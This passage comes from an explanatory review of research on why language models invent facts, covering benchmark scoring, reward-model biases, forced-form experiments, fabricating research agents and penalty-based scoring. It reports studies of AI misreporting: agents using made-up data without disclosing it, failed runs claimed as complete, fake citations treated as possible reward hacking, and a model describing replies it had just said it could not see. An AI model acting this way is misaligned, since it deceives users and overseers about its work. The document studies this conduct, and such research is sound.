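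The survey shows that prominent benchmarks rarely give credit for a blank answer, but ten benchmarks is a small sample. One of the leaderboards had already stopped updating, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a larger collection behind another includes tests where "I don't know" is the right answer. More importantly, few of the ten ask for the kind of obscure facts found in biographies. SWE-bench gives no credit for a blank, which seems fair because the software remains broken. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that a habit of always attempting mathematics and programming problems carries over to questions about birthdays.

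On SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. The newer GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions and got only 16.0% right, but it made far fewer errors. The older model's accuracy was 4.6 points higher, but it gave about 12 additional wrong answers for each additional right one. OpenAI's announcement of the preprint quotes figures from its GPT-5 documentation that put the gap at 2 points in accuracy and 49 points in errors.

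GPT-5-mini, the newer model, scored lower than o4-mini because it left questions blank, not because it had less knowledge. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. A leaderboard based on ordinary accuracy would have ranked them in the wrong order.

### Can a language model decline to answer?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the idea that a model guesses because guessing is rewarded. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, must always produce a next word, so in their view it can only guess, and incentives cannot change that. They also argue that its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not whether the model has the relevant information. On this view, rewards for abstaining could teach a model to write "I don't know" but not when to write it.

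A model must always produce words, but those words can be "I don't know". Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce this phrase as one more pattern. The pattern is useful if it appears in the right places, and the results for GPT-5-mini suggest that it often does. When free to abstain, the model answered little more than a third as many SimpleQA questions as when told to guess. If it had abstained regardless of what it knew, its correct answers would have fallen in the same proportion, from 21.8% to about 8%, but they fell only to 16.0%. Some signal, whether or not it counts as self-knowledge, separated many of the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't.

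OpenAI's announcement adds that it can be easier for a model to recognize its limits than to answer correctly. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little has to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct.

Ackermann and Emanuilov also cite their own experiments with a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks a model's claims against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail. They report that it prevented all false answers. This shows that an outside check works where someone has compiled the facts, much as OpenAI's imaginary program with a database would, but not that better incentives would fail. Ackermann and Emanuilov allow that incentives may reduce guessing, and Kalai and colleagues predict that they will, so the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. They still disagree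 about whether a model can become reliable without outside help.

### Do benchmark scores steer training?

A scoring rule affects a model only if developers act on the scores. Kalai and colleagues say developers do so when they choose data, network designs and training methods, and they cite the documents that accompany new models. Google's document for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, reported results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The 2025 *AI Index*, an annual report from Stanford University, noted that hallucination benchmarks had struggled to gain traction. This is evidence of what developers advertise, but it only suggests what they train for. Santosh Vempala, who wrote the preprint with OpenAI co-authors, described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it.

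An example from Kalai and colleagues shows that accuracy alone doesn't decide which models are released. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, and published the comparison. Kalai and colleagues also say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, and this happened while accuracy was still the usual headline figure. Developers evidently have other reasons to reduce invention, such as complaints from users, so the incentive to guess may slow progress without preventing it. For instance, a simple consistency check reduced errors in all four leading models Kalai and colleagues tried it on, but it also reduced the models' accuracy, which would make it harder to justify to anyone watching a leaderboard.

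Developers can also use accuracy directly as the reward in training. For tasks with checkable answers, they often use reinforcement learning in which a program rewards only correct answers. A wrong answer and a blank then both earn 0, as on most of the surveyed benchmarks, but here training uses the score to update the model. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) treats this standard reward as a special case of a more general one, with the error penalty set to zero, and describes the resulting model as always answering. This kind of training is probably the strongest link between accuracy and guessing, at least for the kinds of task developers train on this way.

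### What raters and reward models prefer

Most questions that users ask have no answer a program can check. For these, developers often ask people which of two replies is better, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. The assistant then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the incentive argument to this stage and concludes that rewarding confidence and length would push a model towards detailed fabrication. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but other researchers have tested reward models directly.

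Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A sensible reward model that knows the subject should rank the possibilities in this order:

1. correct and direct
2. correct and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and direct

All five reward models significantly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, which reverses the last two places in the ranking. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged.

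Reward models' bias against hedged answers appears fairly shallow. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguished hedged from direct answers, and removed it. The models then tended to score hedged answers higher on questions where they had ranked the answers wrongly, and direct answers higher where they had ranked them correctly. So the models had some information about their own reliability, but the general bias against hedging had hidden it.

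These were open reward models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the leading companies' own models may behave differently. Fein and colleagues also tested hedged answers, not refusals, so their results don't show how a reward model would score a plain "I don't know" against an invented date. A written rubric can favour the honest reply. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for rating honesty from 1 to 5, which gives 3 to "I don't know" and 1 to a confident answer that is entirely wrong. However, it also gives 3 to a confident answer with minor errors. A biography with one invented date might fall into that category, and would then score the same as declining to write the biography.

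Reward models may have learned from people to penalize hedging. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies which found that human raters mark down expressions of uncertainty and notice fewer factual errors when a text sounds assertive. If raters miss the error in a confident reply, training on their choices rewards both the error and the confidence.

People don't treat every hedge alike, though. In a user study, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared hedges placed exactly on an AI system's wrong answers with hedges based on the system's own uncertainty. The perfectly placed hedges lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 59% to 34% and had no significant effect on acceptance of correct ones. Only 69% of the hedges based on the system's uncertainty fell on errors. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% for the wrong answers they marked, which was not statistically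 significant, and from 87% to 49% for the correct answers they marked.

Accepting an answer is not the same as rating it, so the study is only indirect evidence about training data. But it suggests why hedged answers could get lower ratings even from sensible raters, unless they deliberately give credit for honesty. A badly placed hedge makes a good answer look worse, and a well-placed one alerts the rater to an error they might have missed.

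Models don't hedge most of their wrong answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that they hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. These hedges would help a reader little, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. We would expect this pattern if training discouraged hedging, but a model that couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones would produce much the same figures.

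### Separating incentive from inability

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to distinguish these two explanations. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. An invented reference would be an example, because it looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check. Naboulsi notes that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes but don't run an experiment to separate them.

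Naboulsi wrote 900 questions on law, science and medicine. A third asked for well-known sources, a third for real but obscure ones, and a third concerned things that don't exist, so any source a model gave would be invented. A model is unlikely to remember the obscure sources and can't know the nonexistent ones. If it invents only because it can't retrieve the source, it should behave similarly on both groups. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase invention most where the incentive to invent was strongest, and publicly registered this prediction before running any model.

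In Naboulsi's tests of 12 versions of open models, taken from different stages of training, post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Explicitly asking for citations sharply raised the rate in post-trained models but not in base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't account for the result. But the increase was not concentrated where Naboulsi had predicted, even after he added three models to give the test more statistical power.

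Naboulsi's own verdict on whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, so a post-trained model may invent sources because it was asked for some, when a base model might have ignored the request. Settling the question would require changing only the reward during training, which Naboulsi didn't do. His results still count against a purely architectural explanation, since post-training greatly changed the rate of fake citations without changing the type of network.

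### Does the argument explain padding?

Scoring only for accuracy gives a model no reason to pad. If a user asks when Brennike was born, a paragraph about Danish waterways scores 0, the same as a blank, while a guessed date has at least a small chance of scoring 1. A model trained only to be accurate on short questions should therefore invent a date rather than pad.

The pretraining theorems don't predict padding either. OpenAI's preprint suggests treating a biography as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, so a biography full of true but empty sentences counts as valid. Such sentences are common in human writing, and a model that imitates it well will reproduce them whether or not it has the facts. Zhang and colleagues offered an explanation for wordy replies that doesn't involve rewards. They suggested that an unsure model begins with a safe word and then has to finish the sentence.

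Scores for whole replies are a more likely incentive. WildBench's instructions describe a reply worth 5 or 6 points as having faults such as missing key information. A padded biography with no dates could get that score, while a plain "I don't know" might get 3 or 4.

Reward models can favour padding too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness. By vagueness they mean making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. In their example, a specific answer on the benefits of exercise mentions reduced visceral fat and a lower risk of diabetes, while a vague one says that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being". For each feature, they compared the choices of four reward models with the majority view of three people on 100 pairs of answers.

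The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for both vagueness and jargon, and they favoured vague answers much more often than people did. Over all the features, people slightly tended to avoid the exaggerated version (a correlation of −0.12), while the reward models clearly tended to favour it (+0.36). Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove false, so the training data may rarely penalise them. If so, a model that lacks a fact could pad its answer and still score well without risking an error.

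This supports the explanation that models pad because they are rewarded for it, though the incentive comes from reward models rather than benchmark accuracy. The incentive also seems to vary between reward models. When Fein and colleagues compared short and long correct solutions to school mathematics problems, the oldest of their five reward models favoured the long ones, while several newer ones penalised length so heavily that they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. They did not test vagueness, and a reward model that penalises long solutions could still reward a short, empty paragraph. *Reward Bias Substitution* also points out that longer replies are usually preferred partly because their content is better, so a developer who removes the preference entirely may discourage useful detail along with the padding.

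## Inventing because an answer is demanded

If wrong answers and blanks score the same, a model that is unsure of a date scores best by guessing. But models also invent details when they seem able to tell that the information is missing. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked GPT-5.5 how people had reacted to a social-media post without showing it any replies. The model nearly always said it had no replies to go on when it answered in ordinary prose, but when it had to fill in a form about the same post, it described the public mood every time.

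Forms like this are common in software built on language models. Another program has to read the output, so developers ask for JSON, a text format made up of named fields with a value in each. A schema lists the fields and what each may contain. It can make a field required and restrict it to a fixed list of values, such as "positive", "negative" and "mixed".

### Questions the input cannot answer

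Usman, an independent researcher, wrote 40 posts on subjects such as health and personal finance. Each post came with figures, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. He also wrote 20 customer-support tickets that gave details such as the length and priority of a call, with a note that nobody had transcribed it. He calls these inputs unanswerable by construction. Because the posts are made up, the model can't have learned the replies in training, so a program can count any specific claim about the replies as an invention without a reference answer.

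Each model answered the same question about the same post in three formats:

- Free prose: two to four sentences.
- Form with an escape option: every field accepts "insufficient evidence" or an empty value.
- Form with required fields: the model must choose a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and give a representative reaction, with no option for missing evidence.

The table shows how often 13 models invented an answer about the posts. Most figures come from 40 trials.

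| Model | Free prose | Form with an escape option | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused the form in 40 of 40 trials) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused the form in 39 of 53 trials) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

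GPT-5.5 invented an answer only when the form left no room for an honest one. It had the same information each time, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the results. JSON isn't the cause either, because the model invented nothing when the form had an escape option.

Usman concludes more broadly that the form itself causes hallucination, noting that ten of the 13 models invented an answer in 100% of trials with required fields. But the nine open models already invented an answer in about 91% of prose trials on average, so a form could not make most of them much worse. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with a form than in prose. Haiku 4.5 invented answers in more than half of the trials when it could write prose or choose the escape option, but never with required fields. So the evidence that a model will invent information it can tell is missing comes mainly from GPT-5.5.

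Usman also tried telling models not to infer sentiment. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%. When the model had to fill in required fields, the instruction made no difference to four of the six models he tested, including GPT-5.5. It did stop the open model Phi-4 from inventing anything, but Phi-4 filled the whole form with empty values. These results come from only ten trials per model.

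### A mood but no quotation

On the support tickets, GPT-5.5 again invented nothing in prose or with an escape option, and something in every form with required fields. The results for individual fields are more varied. It invented the customer's sentiment in 20 of 20 trials and the customer's complaints in 3, but it never invented a quotation. In that field it wrote that no quote was available. (The paper's abstract says that the model "quotes customers it never heard", which these counts contradict.)

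Usman's explanation is that a text field leaves room for a disclaimer that a fixed list doesn't. Another possible explanation is that the model had more evidence when it chose a sentiment. If a ticket shows high priority and three earlier contacts, for example, "frustrated" is a fair guess about the customer, though Usman still counts it as an invention. But GPT-5.5 didn't make this guess when it could choose "insufficient evidence", so the lack of that option still seems to be what mattered.

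The Claude models invented nothing about the customers in any format. Sonnet 4.6, which had described unseen crowds in 90% of its forms, refused the ticket form in all 20 trials. Usman suggests that safety training may lead models to treat inventing one person's words as worse than summarising a crowd. He also points out that the ticket form asked for a word-for-word quotation, which makes the missing evidence harder to overlook.

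### Making refusal impossible

In these tests, the prompt asked for a form, but the model could still write something else. Usman therefore ran five of the open models with constrained decoding, in which software blocks every next token that would break the schema, so the model can't refuse in prose. The models invented answers in 98–100% of trials without an escape option and in all trials with one.

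Each of the five models had 40 trials with the escape option. They never used it for sentiment, themes or the representative reaction, but did use it 12 times for a fourth field, on how controversial the post was. Usman concludes that the models can use the escape option but decline to when it would mean giving up an answer.

That is a lot to infer from 12 cases, all from two of the models. The five models had also invented answers in 82–100% of their prose trials, so they may not have recognised that the evidence was missing. The test shows that making an escape option available isn't enough to stop these models inventing answers, but it doesn't show that they knew the evidence was missing. Usman did not run GPT-5.5, the model that evidently could recognise missing evidence, under the same constraint.

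### Honest answers that break the form

Haiku 4.5's refusals were honest, and a person reading them would have understood why the form was blank. But a program expecting JSON would treat a paragraph of explanation as an error. Usman calls this problem the refusal tax. A company whose software keeps failing on such replies may be tempted to switch to a model that always fills in the form.

On the support tickets, Opus 4.8 returned valid JSON in its own layout, with a status of "insufficient data" and a reason. The developer's program would reject that layout, but the developer could easily adapt the program to read the status. On the posts, only GPT-5.5 with the escape option never invented anything or returned a broken form.

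A model that refused every form would also score 0% for invention, so Usman included answerable versions of the inputs. When the tickets contained a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every required field correctly in all 20 trials, so they had refused the other forms because evidence was missing, not out of general caution. In a similar control for the posts, three replies all took the same side. This control also checked that the judge of the prose answers did not mistake a justified summary for an invention.

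An escape value in every required field takes little effort to add, and on this evidence it works well for GPT-5.5 and fairly well for Opus 4.8. It also makes grading easier. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of how well models copy information from documents into forms, distinguishes a field marked as empty from one missing from the output. It counts a filled field as a hallucination if the document has no value for it, and a missing field as an omission if the document does have a value. In a form for Otto Brennike's biography, marking the birth date as empty would be an honest omission, while leaving out the field would usually be a silent one.

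### Is a filled field a claim?

Invention means stating a detail as fact, and a model that picks "positive" from a list may not be doing that, because some developers explicitly ask for placeholders. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests models on extracting information from images, tells them in its prompt how to fill a required field when they can't find the value. They should normally write a row of # signs in a text field and choose the first option in a field with a fixed list. If "positive" is the first option, a model may have chosen it only because it couldn't find the value.

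Unlike the row of # signs, which is obviously a placeholder, the first option on the list looks like a real answer. A manager who sees "mixed" on a dashboard will take it as a finding, so to the reader it is an invention, whatever the model was doing. GPT-5.5 also listed themes supposedly found in the unseen replies, which is hard to regard as filling space.

If the filled fields count as claims, they come close to lies by Ren and colleagues' test, because GPT-5.5 consistently said in prose that it had no reply data, then described the replies when the form required an answer. But Usman's test doesn't establish that the model intended to mislead. It would help to ask the model, after it had filled in the form, whether it had seen any replies.

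Chance can't explain the difference between GPT-5.5's 2% and 100%, since the 95% confidence intervals are 0–13% and 91–100%. The study's other limits matter more. It has one author and covers two kinds of input, both in English. He generated the posts from templates, so 40 of them provide less evidence than 40 unrelated documents would. A language-model judge scored the prose answers, while a program scored the forms. The judge agreed with a second one on 93% of answers, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61.

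Usman also used GPT-5.5 and the Claude models through their makers' command-line coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. He argues that any such instructions would make the effect look smaller. They could also make it look larger, because the makers of a coding tool have good reason to instruct the model to return complete output in the requested format.

### Looking inside the model

If a model can write that evidence is missing, its internal activity must carry some trace of that absence. Researchers have looked for such traces, mostly in smaller open models.

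Anthropic proposed one mechanism in 2025, after tracing and altering internal activity in one of its Claude models. In this account, the model says by default that it can't answer a question, but recognising a familiar name suppresses that default. The model can then invent an answer if it knows the name but not the fact. A model that had often read Brennike's name, but never his birth date, would be at particular risk. This mechanism involves a model misjudging what it knows, so it doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 would describe replies it had just said it couldn't see.

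Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how a model settles on answering. Before a model writes a token, it gives every possible token a score. The researchers collected the tokens that begin abstentions such as "I don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and treated all others as the start of an answer. For each question they then calculated

margin = highest score of an answering token − highest score of an abstaining token

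A margin of zero or more indicates that the model is about to answer. The margin's sign matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases.

The tests covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three sets of questions, including reading passages with the answer missing. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81 (chance is 0.5), so the models evidently registered some difference, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

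To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to individual components of the network, each of which adds to it or subtracts from it. Their method has three steps:

1. Put an adjustable gate on every component, and train the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. From that starting point, continue the training with added pressure to open all the gates, and note which stay closed. These components promote abstention.
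3. Return to the same starting point, apply pressure to close all the gates, and note which stay open. These components promote answering.

The components that withstood the pressure make up the "circuit", typically about 5% of the total. Those that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention tend to act in later ones and are often too weak to reverse the decision to answer.

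Moderately strengthening the abstaining components reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small classifier that used the activity of the whole circuit was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models' own margin at deciding whether to answer or abstain, and it cut needless abstentions to 12.7%. The models therefore contain information about answerability that they don't fully use.

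This doesn't show that a model detects that a question is unanswerable and answers anyway. The classifier learned from labelled examples which patterns go with unanswerable questions, but the model itself may never use those patterns to identify such questions. The components also have less distinct roles than their names suggest. When Nguyen and colleagues switched off those that promote answering, far more decisions changed from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the reverse (3.4%). They explain that these components also help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

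Nguyen and colleagues also limit their study to questions that can't be answered from the information available or that have no definite answer. They don't examine wrong answers to questions that do have an answer, such as when Brennike was born.

### Knowing and saying in mathematics

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, tried to separate what a model registers about a problem from what it outputs. They used 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, made by removing necessary information or adding a contradiction. In one variant, the task is to count licence plates whose first two letters must be both different and the same. Llama 3.1 8B worked through it step by step and answered 1,170.

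They trained two probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The knowledge probe predicts whether the problem is solvable, and the verbalization probe predicts whether the model will respond as if it is. On the licence plates, the knowledge probe correctly predicted "unsolvable" and the verbalization probe correctly predicted that Llama would offer a solution.

Across seven models, the knowledge probe had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.87 and the verbalization probe 0.83 to 0.94. The verbalization probe's readings differed more than the knowledge probe's between unsolvable problems on which a model abstained and those on which it made up a solution. Warning the models that a problem might be unsolvable also mostly changed the verbalization reading. For Gemma 4 31B, the warning changed only that reading in 34.6% of cases and only the knowledge reading in 6.6%.

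Xiros and colleagues conclude that fabrication happens mainly in what the model says, not in what it knows. Part of this result follows from their method. They trained the verbalization probe to distinguish responses that abstain from responses that offer a solution, so we would expect its readings to differ more between those two groups. The knowledge probe measures what a classifier can extract from the model, which the model itself may not rely on. For Llama 3.1 8B, the knowledge probe was only modestly better than chance.

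A stronger test is to change the internal activity and see whether the output changes. Xiros and colleagues did this by adding a signal along the direction each probe had found. In Qwen3-4B, this increased abstention, but strong signals applied throughout a response also made the model abandon 60–80% of the solvable problems, up from about 1%. Applying the signal only where the knowledge probe indicated an unsolvable problem avoided most of that damage. In Gemma and Llama, the same procedure shifted the internal readings but had no measurable effect on how often the models abstained, so whatever the probes detect in those two models doesn't seem to control the decision to abstain.

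### Agents that have to deliver a report

A research agent faces the same problem as a model that must fill in a required field, but across a whole report. Its user wants particular sections, tables and figures, and the evidence for some of them may not exist.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested agents based on seven models on three tasks in which the data file was empty or severely inadequate. One file of sensor readings contained nine column headings and no data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C, and drew up a maintenance schedule for four machines that the file did not mention.

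Each agent did each task three times under each of two prompts, for 63 runs per prompt. The first prompt forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure before it had finished the report. The second left out those rules. Agents used made-up data without disclosing it in 13 runs (20.6%) under the first prompt and in 2 (3.2%) under the second. The number of runs completed with made-up data hardly changed, at 36 and 35. Yang and colleagues conclude that pressure to finish affects whether agents admit to making up data, not whether they do it.

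The second half of that conclusion is doubtful because the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. The paper says that every model generated synthetic data in all three tasks, which doesn't match its figure of 36 of 63. The 13 undisclosed cases may be separate from the 36, since adding the two groups in the first round gives the 81% problem rate that the paper reports for these tasks. In that case, agents made up data in 49 runs with the pressure and 37 without it, so removing the pressure made them less likely both to make up data and to conceal it. Undisclosed invention fell sharply on either reading, though the evidence comes from only three tasks. A report that clearly labels its data as synthetic doesn't present invention as fact, but Yang and colleagues found that agents often disclosed a limitation in one section and left their main findings unchanged.

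Agents also invent data when their own work fails. In *PRBench* (2026), agents had to reproduce physics papers, and on several tasks they wrote plausible simulation code that ran into errors. They then filled the required data files with rough approximations, values typed directly into the code or curves fitted by hand, instead of finding the cause of the errors. The files had the right format, so the substitution was hard to spot from the results alone.

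Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, examined 100 web-search reports from each of two systems, with GPT-5 as the judge. They found claims that the retrieved sources didn't support in 25 reports from one system and 80 from the other, and noticed that such claims often filled gaps in a structure that the task required. The systems used different models and different software, so we can't tell which caused the difference. Some of the unsupported claims may be facts that the models learned in training.

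In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), the OPPO AI Agent Team classified the failures in about 1,000 reports. The largest category, with 19% of failures, was "strategic content fabrication", meaning professional-sounding terms, methods or references with no factual support. Redundant content, the category closest to padding, made up only 2.5%. These percentages are shares of failures, not of reports. The study did not test what the agents were trying to do, so "strategic" describes the effect on the reader.

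A better test of invention would include gaps that the researchers know about in advance, as PhantomFill does. *From Intent to Evidence* (2026) describes such a test for research agents. The agent must find the same figure in the quarterly reports of five fund companies, some of which don't publish it. A correct answer leaves the entries for those companies blank, and the agent has to read the reports to know which companies they are.

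Reviewers may not notice when an agent has filled such a gap. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), an AI system wrote papers and an AI reviewer scored them. The researchers once chose a paper that scored 6 over others that scored 6.25 and 6.5, because the higher-scoring papers contained more hallucinated numbers and claims. An agent's final message isn't reliable either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of scientific workflows in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

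Some unsupported numbers in an agent's report are real results that it misreported, for example by copying a figure from the wrong table. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numerical claims in 18 papers written by research agents against the files the agents had produced. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in those files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Telling an agent to admit ignorance wouldn't prevent these errors, because it had the right number or could have looked for it. A simple search for each number in the files would accept 87–95% of the misattributed ones.

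In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents began with more marketable claims and replaced them with negative results as evidence came in from their experiments. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data to support a more appealing conclusion. But some of the researchers' collaborators argued that settling on a negative result too early was similar to reward hacking.

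## Scoring rules that give credit for a blank

If a wrong birth date and a blank both score 0, a model loses nothing by guessing. Many human exams discourage guessing by taking off points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want tests of language models to do the same, and to state the penalty in the question so that a model can judge whether a guess is worth the risk.

### When a guess pays

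Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − L(1 − p)

Since a blank scores 0, answering pays only when this is positive, or p > L(1 − p). Collecting the terms in p gives

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. Without a penalty, t is 0, so any guess that has a chance of being right raises the expected score. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. (OpenAI's 2025 preprint pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which Moon corrects to 3.) On a multiple-choice exam with five options, a penalty of a quarter of a point gives a threshold of 20%, which is how often a blind guess is right, so blind guessing gains nothing on average. C. K. Chow analysed the same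 choice in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it.

An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for a blank. Answering then has an expected score of p, so it gives a higher expected score than a blank only when p exceeds t. Subtracting t from the score for each question and dividing by 1 − t converts it to the first scale, where a right answer earns 1, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), which equals −L. The same formula converts every model's score, so the models' ranking doesn't change.

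Kalai and colleagues mostly use the second version because they find it easier to understand. If a blank earns 75% credit, a model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The two versions are equivalent for a test-taker who works out the expected scores, but a language model may respond differently to the two wordings.

### Different measures, different winners

Three hypothetical models each get the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them, B leaves nearly half blank, and C answers only 11.

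| | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, blank | 45, 55, 0 | 40, 15, 45 | 10, 1, 89 | |
| Accuracy | 45% | 40% | 10% | A |
| Right minus wrong (L = 1) | −10 | 25 | 9 | B |
| Wrong answers as a share of all non-correct replies | 100% | 25% | 1.1% | C |
| Score at L = 3 | −120 | −5 | 7 | C |

The best model depends on the penalty, L. A leads when L is below 0.125, B leads from there to about 2.1, and C leads above that. Once L exceeds 10, a model that left every question blank would beat all three. At L = 3, B does worse than such a model even though 73% of its answers are right, because the break-even accuracy is 75%.

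These comparisons assume that the models would give the same replies whatever the penalty. If B had been told that L was 3, it might have left out its least certain answers. If it had left out ten, four of them right and six wrong, it would have had 36 right and 9 wrong and scored 9, which is more than C. When the examiner applies a penalty only afterwards, a model loses marks partly because it was not told the rule.

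For some models, even a small penalty for wrong answers changes their ranking. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made far more errors, so any penalty above about 0.08 puts GPT-5-mini ahead. With the figures in OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation, the threshold is about 0.04.

Some developers already publish a score that penalises wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports a "net score" of right minus wrong answers. If Anthropic calculated the net score of Claude Mythos 5.1 in the same way, the model scored slightly lower than Mythos 5 because its additional wrong answers slightly outnumbered its additional right ones. The newer model would rank higher on accuracy, or on any score that deducted sufficiently less than one point for each wrong answer.

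Calibration error compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, and Humanity's Last Exam reports it alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues conclude that it can't replace a count of wrong answers as a measure of invention, especially as some users ignore warnings of low confidence. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration error of zero, while one that answered everything correctly at 0% confidence would have the worst possible error.

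### AA-Omniscience

The company Artificial Analysis, which compares language models, uses a penalty of 1 for the main score in its AA-Omniscience test. Jackson and colleagues built the original set of 6,000 questions with an automated system based on GPT-5. The system drew facts from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. It then rewrote or discarded ambiguous questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues also tested models from several companies to make sure the questions were hard enough.

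Models taking the test cannot search the web. Their instructions ask them to say so if they don't know an answer, and add that this is better than getting it wrong. The main score is

100 × (right − wrong)/(all questions)

It runs from −100 to 100. Partially correct answers earn nothing and lose nothing, like blanks.

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a later version could lower the penalty to 0.5. But no model came close to declining everything. The most cautious attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

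Those scores are now out of date. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revision from October, drops questions that had become too easy to separate current models. Most models score lower on it than on the original. Even so, on 1 November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, all at high or maximum settings. Artificial Analysis keeps most of the questions private so that developers can't train on them. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that models have gained from any exposure to the public ones.

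Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but came third on the main score. Readers can reconstruct its results and Gemini 4 Carbon's from the published figures, with small rounding errors.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | 22% |
| Blank or partially correct | about 37% | 10% |
| Score at L = 0.5 | about 56 | 57 |
| Score at L = 1 | 54 | 46 |
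| Score at L = 3 | about 45 | 2 |

The two models would score almost the same with the penalty of 0.5 that Jackson and colleagues suggested, but Carbon would be far ahead with a penalty of 3. Fable 5.1 might have left more questions blank if its instructions had mentioned a penalty of 3, but it was told only that admitting ignorance was better than being wrong, not how much better.

### What the hallucination rate leaves out

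AA-Omniscience also has a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis defines it as

wrong/(wrong + partially correct + blank)

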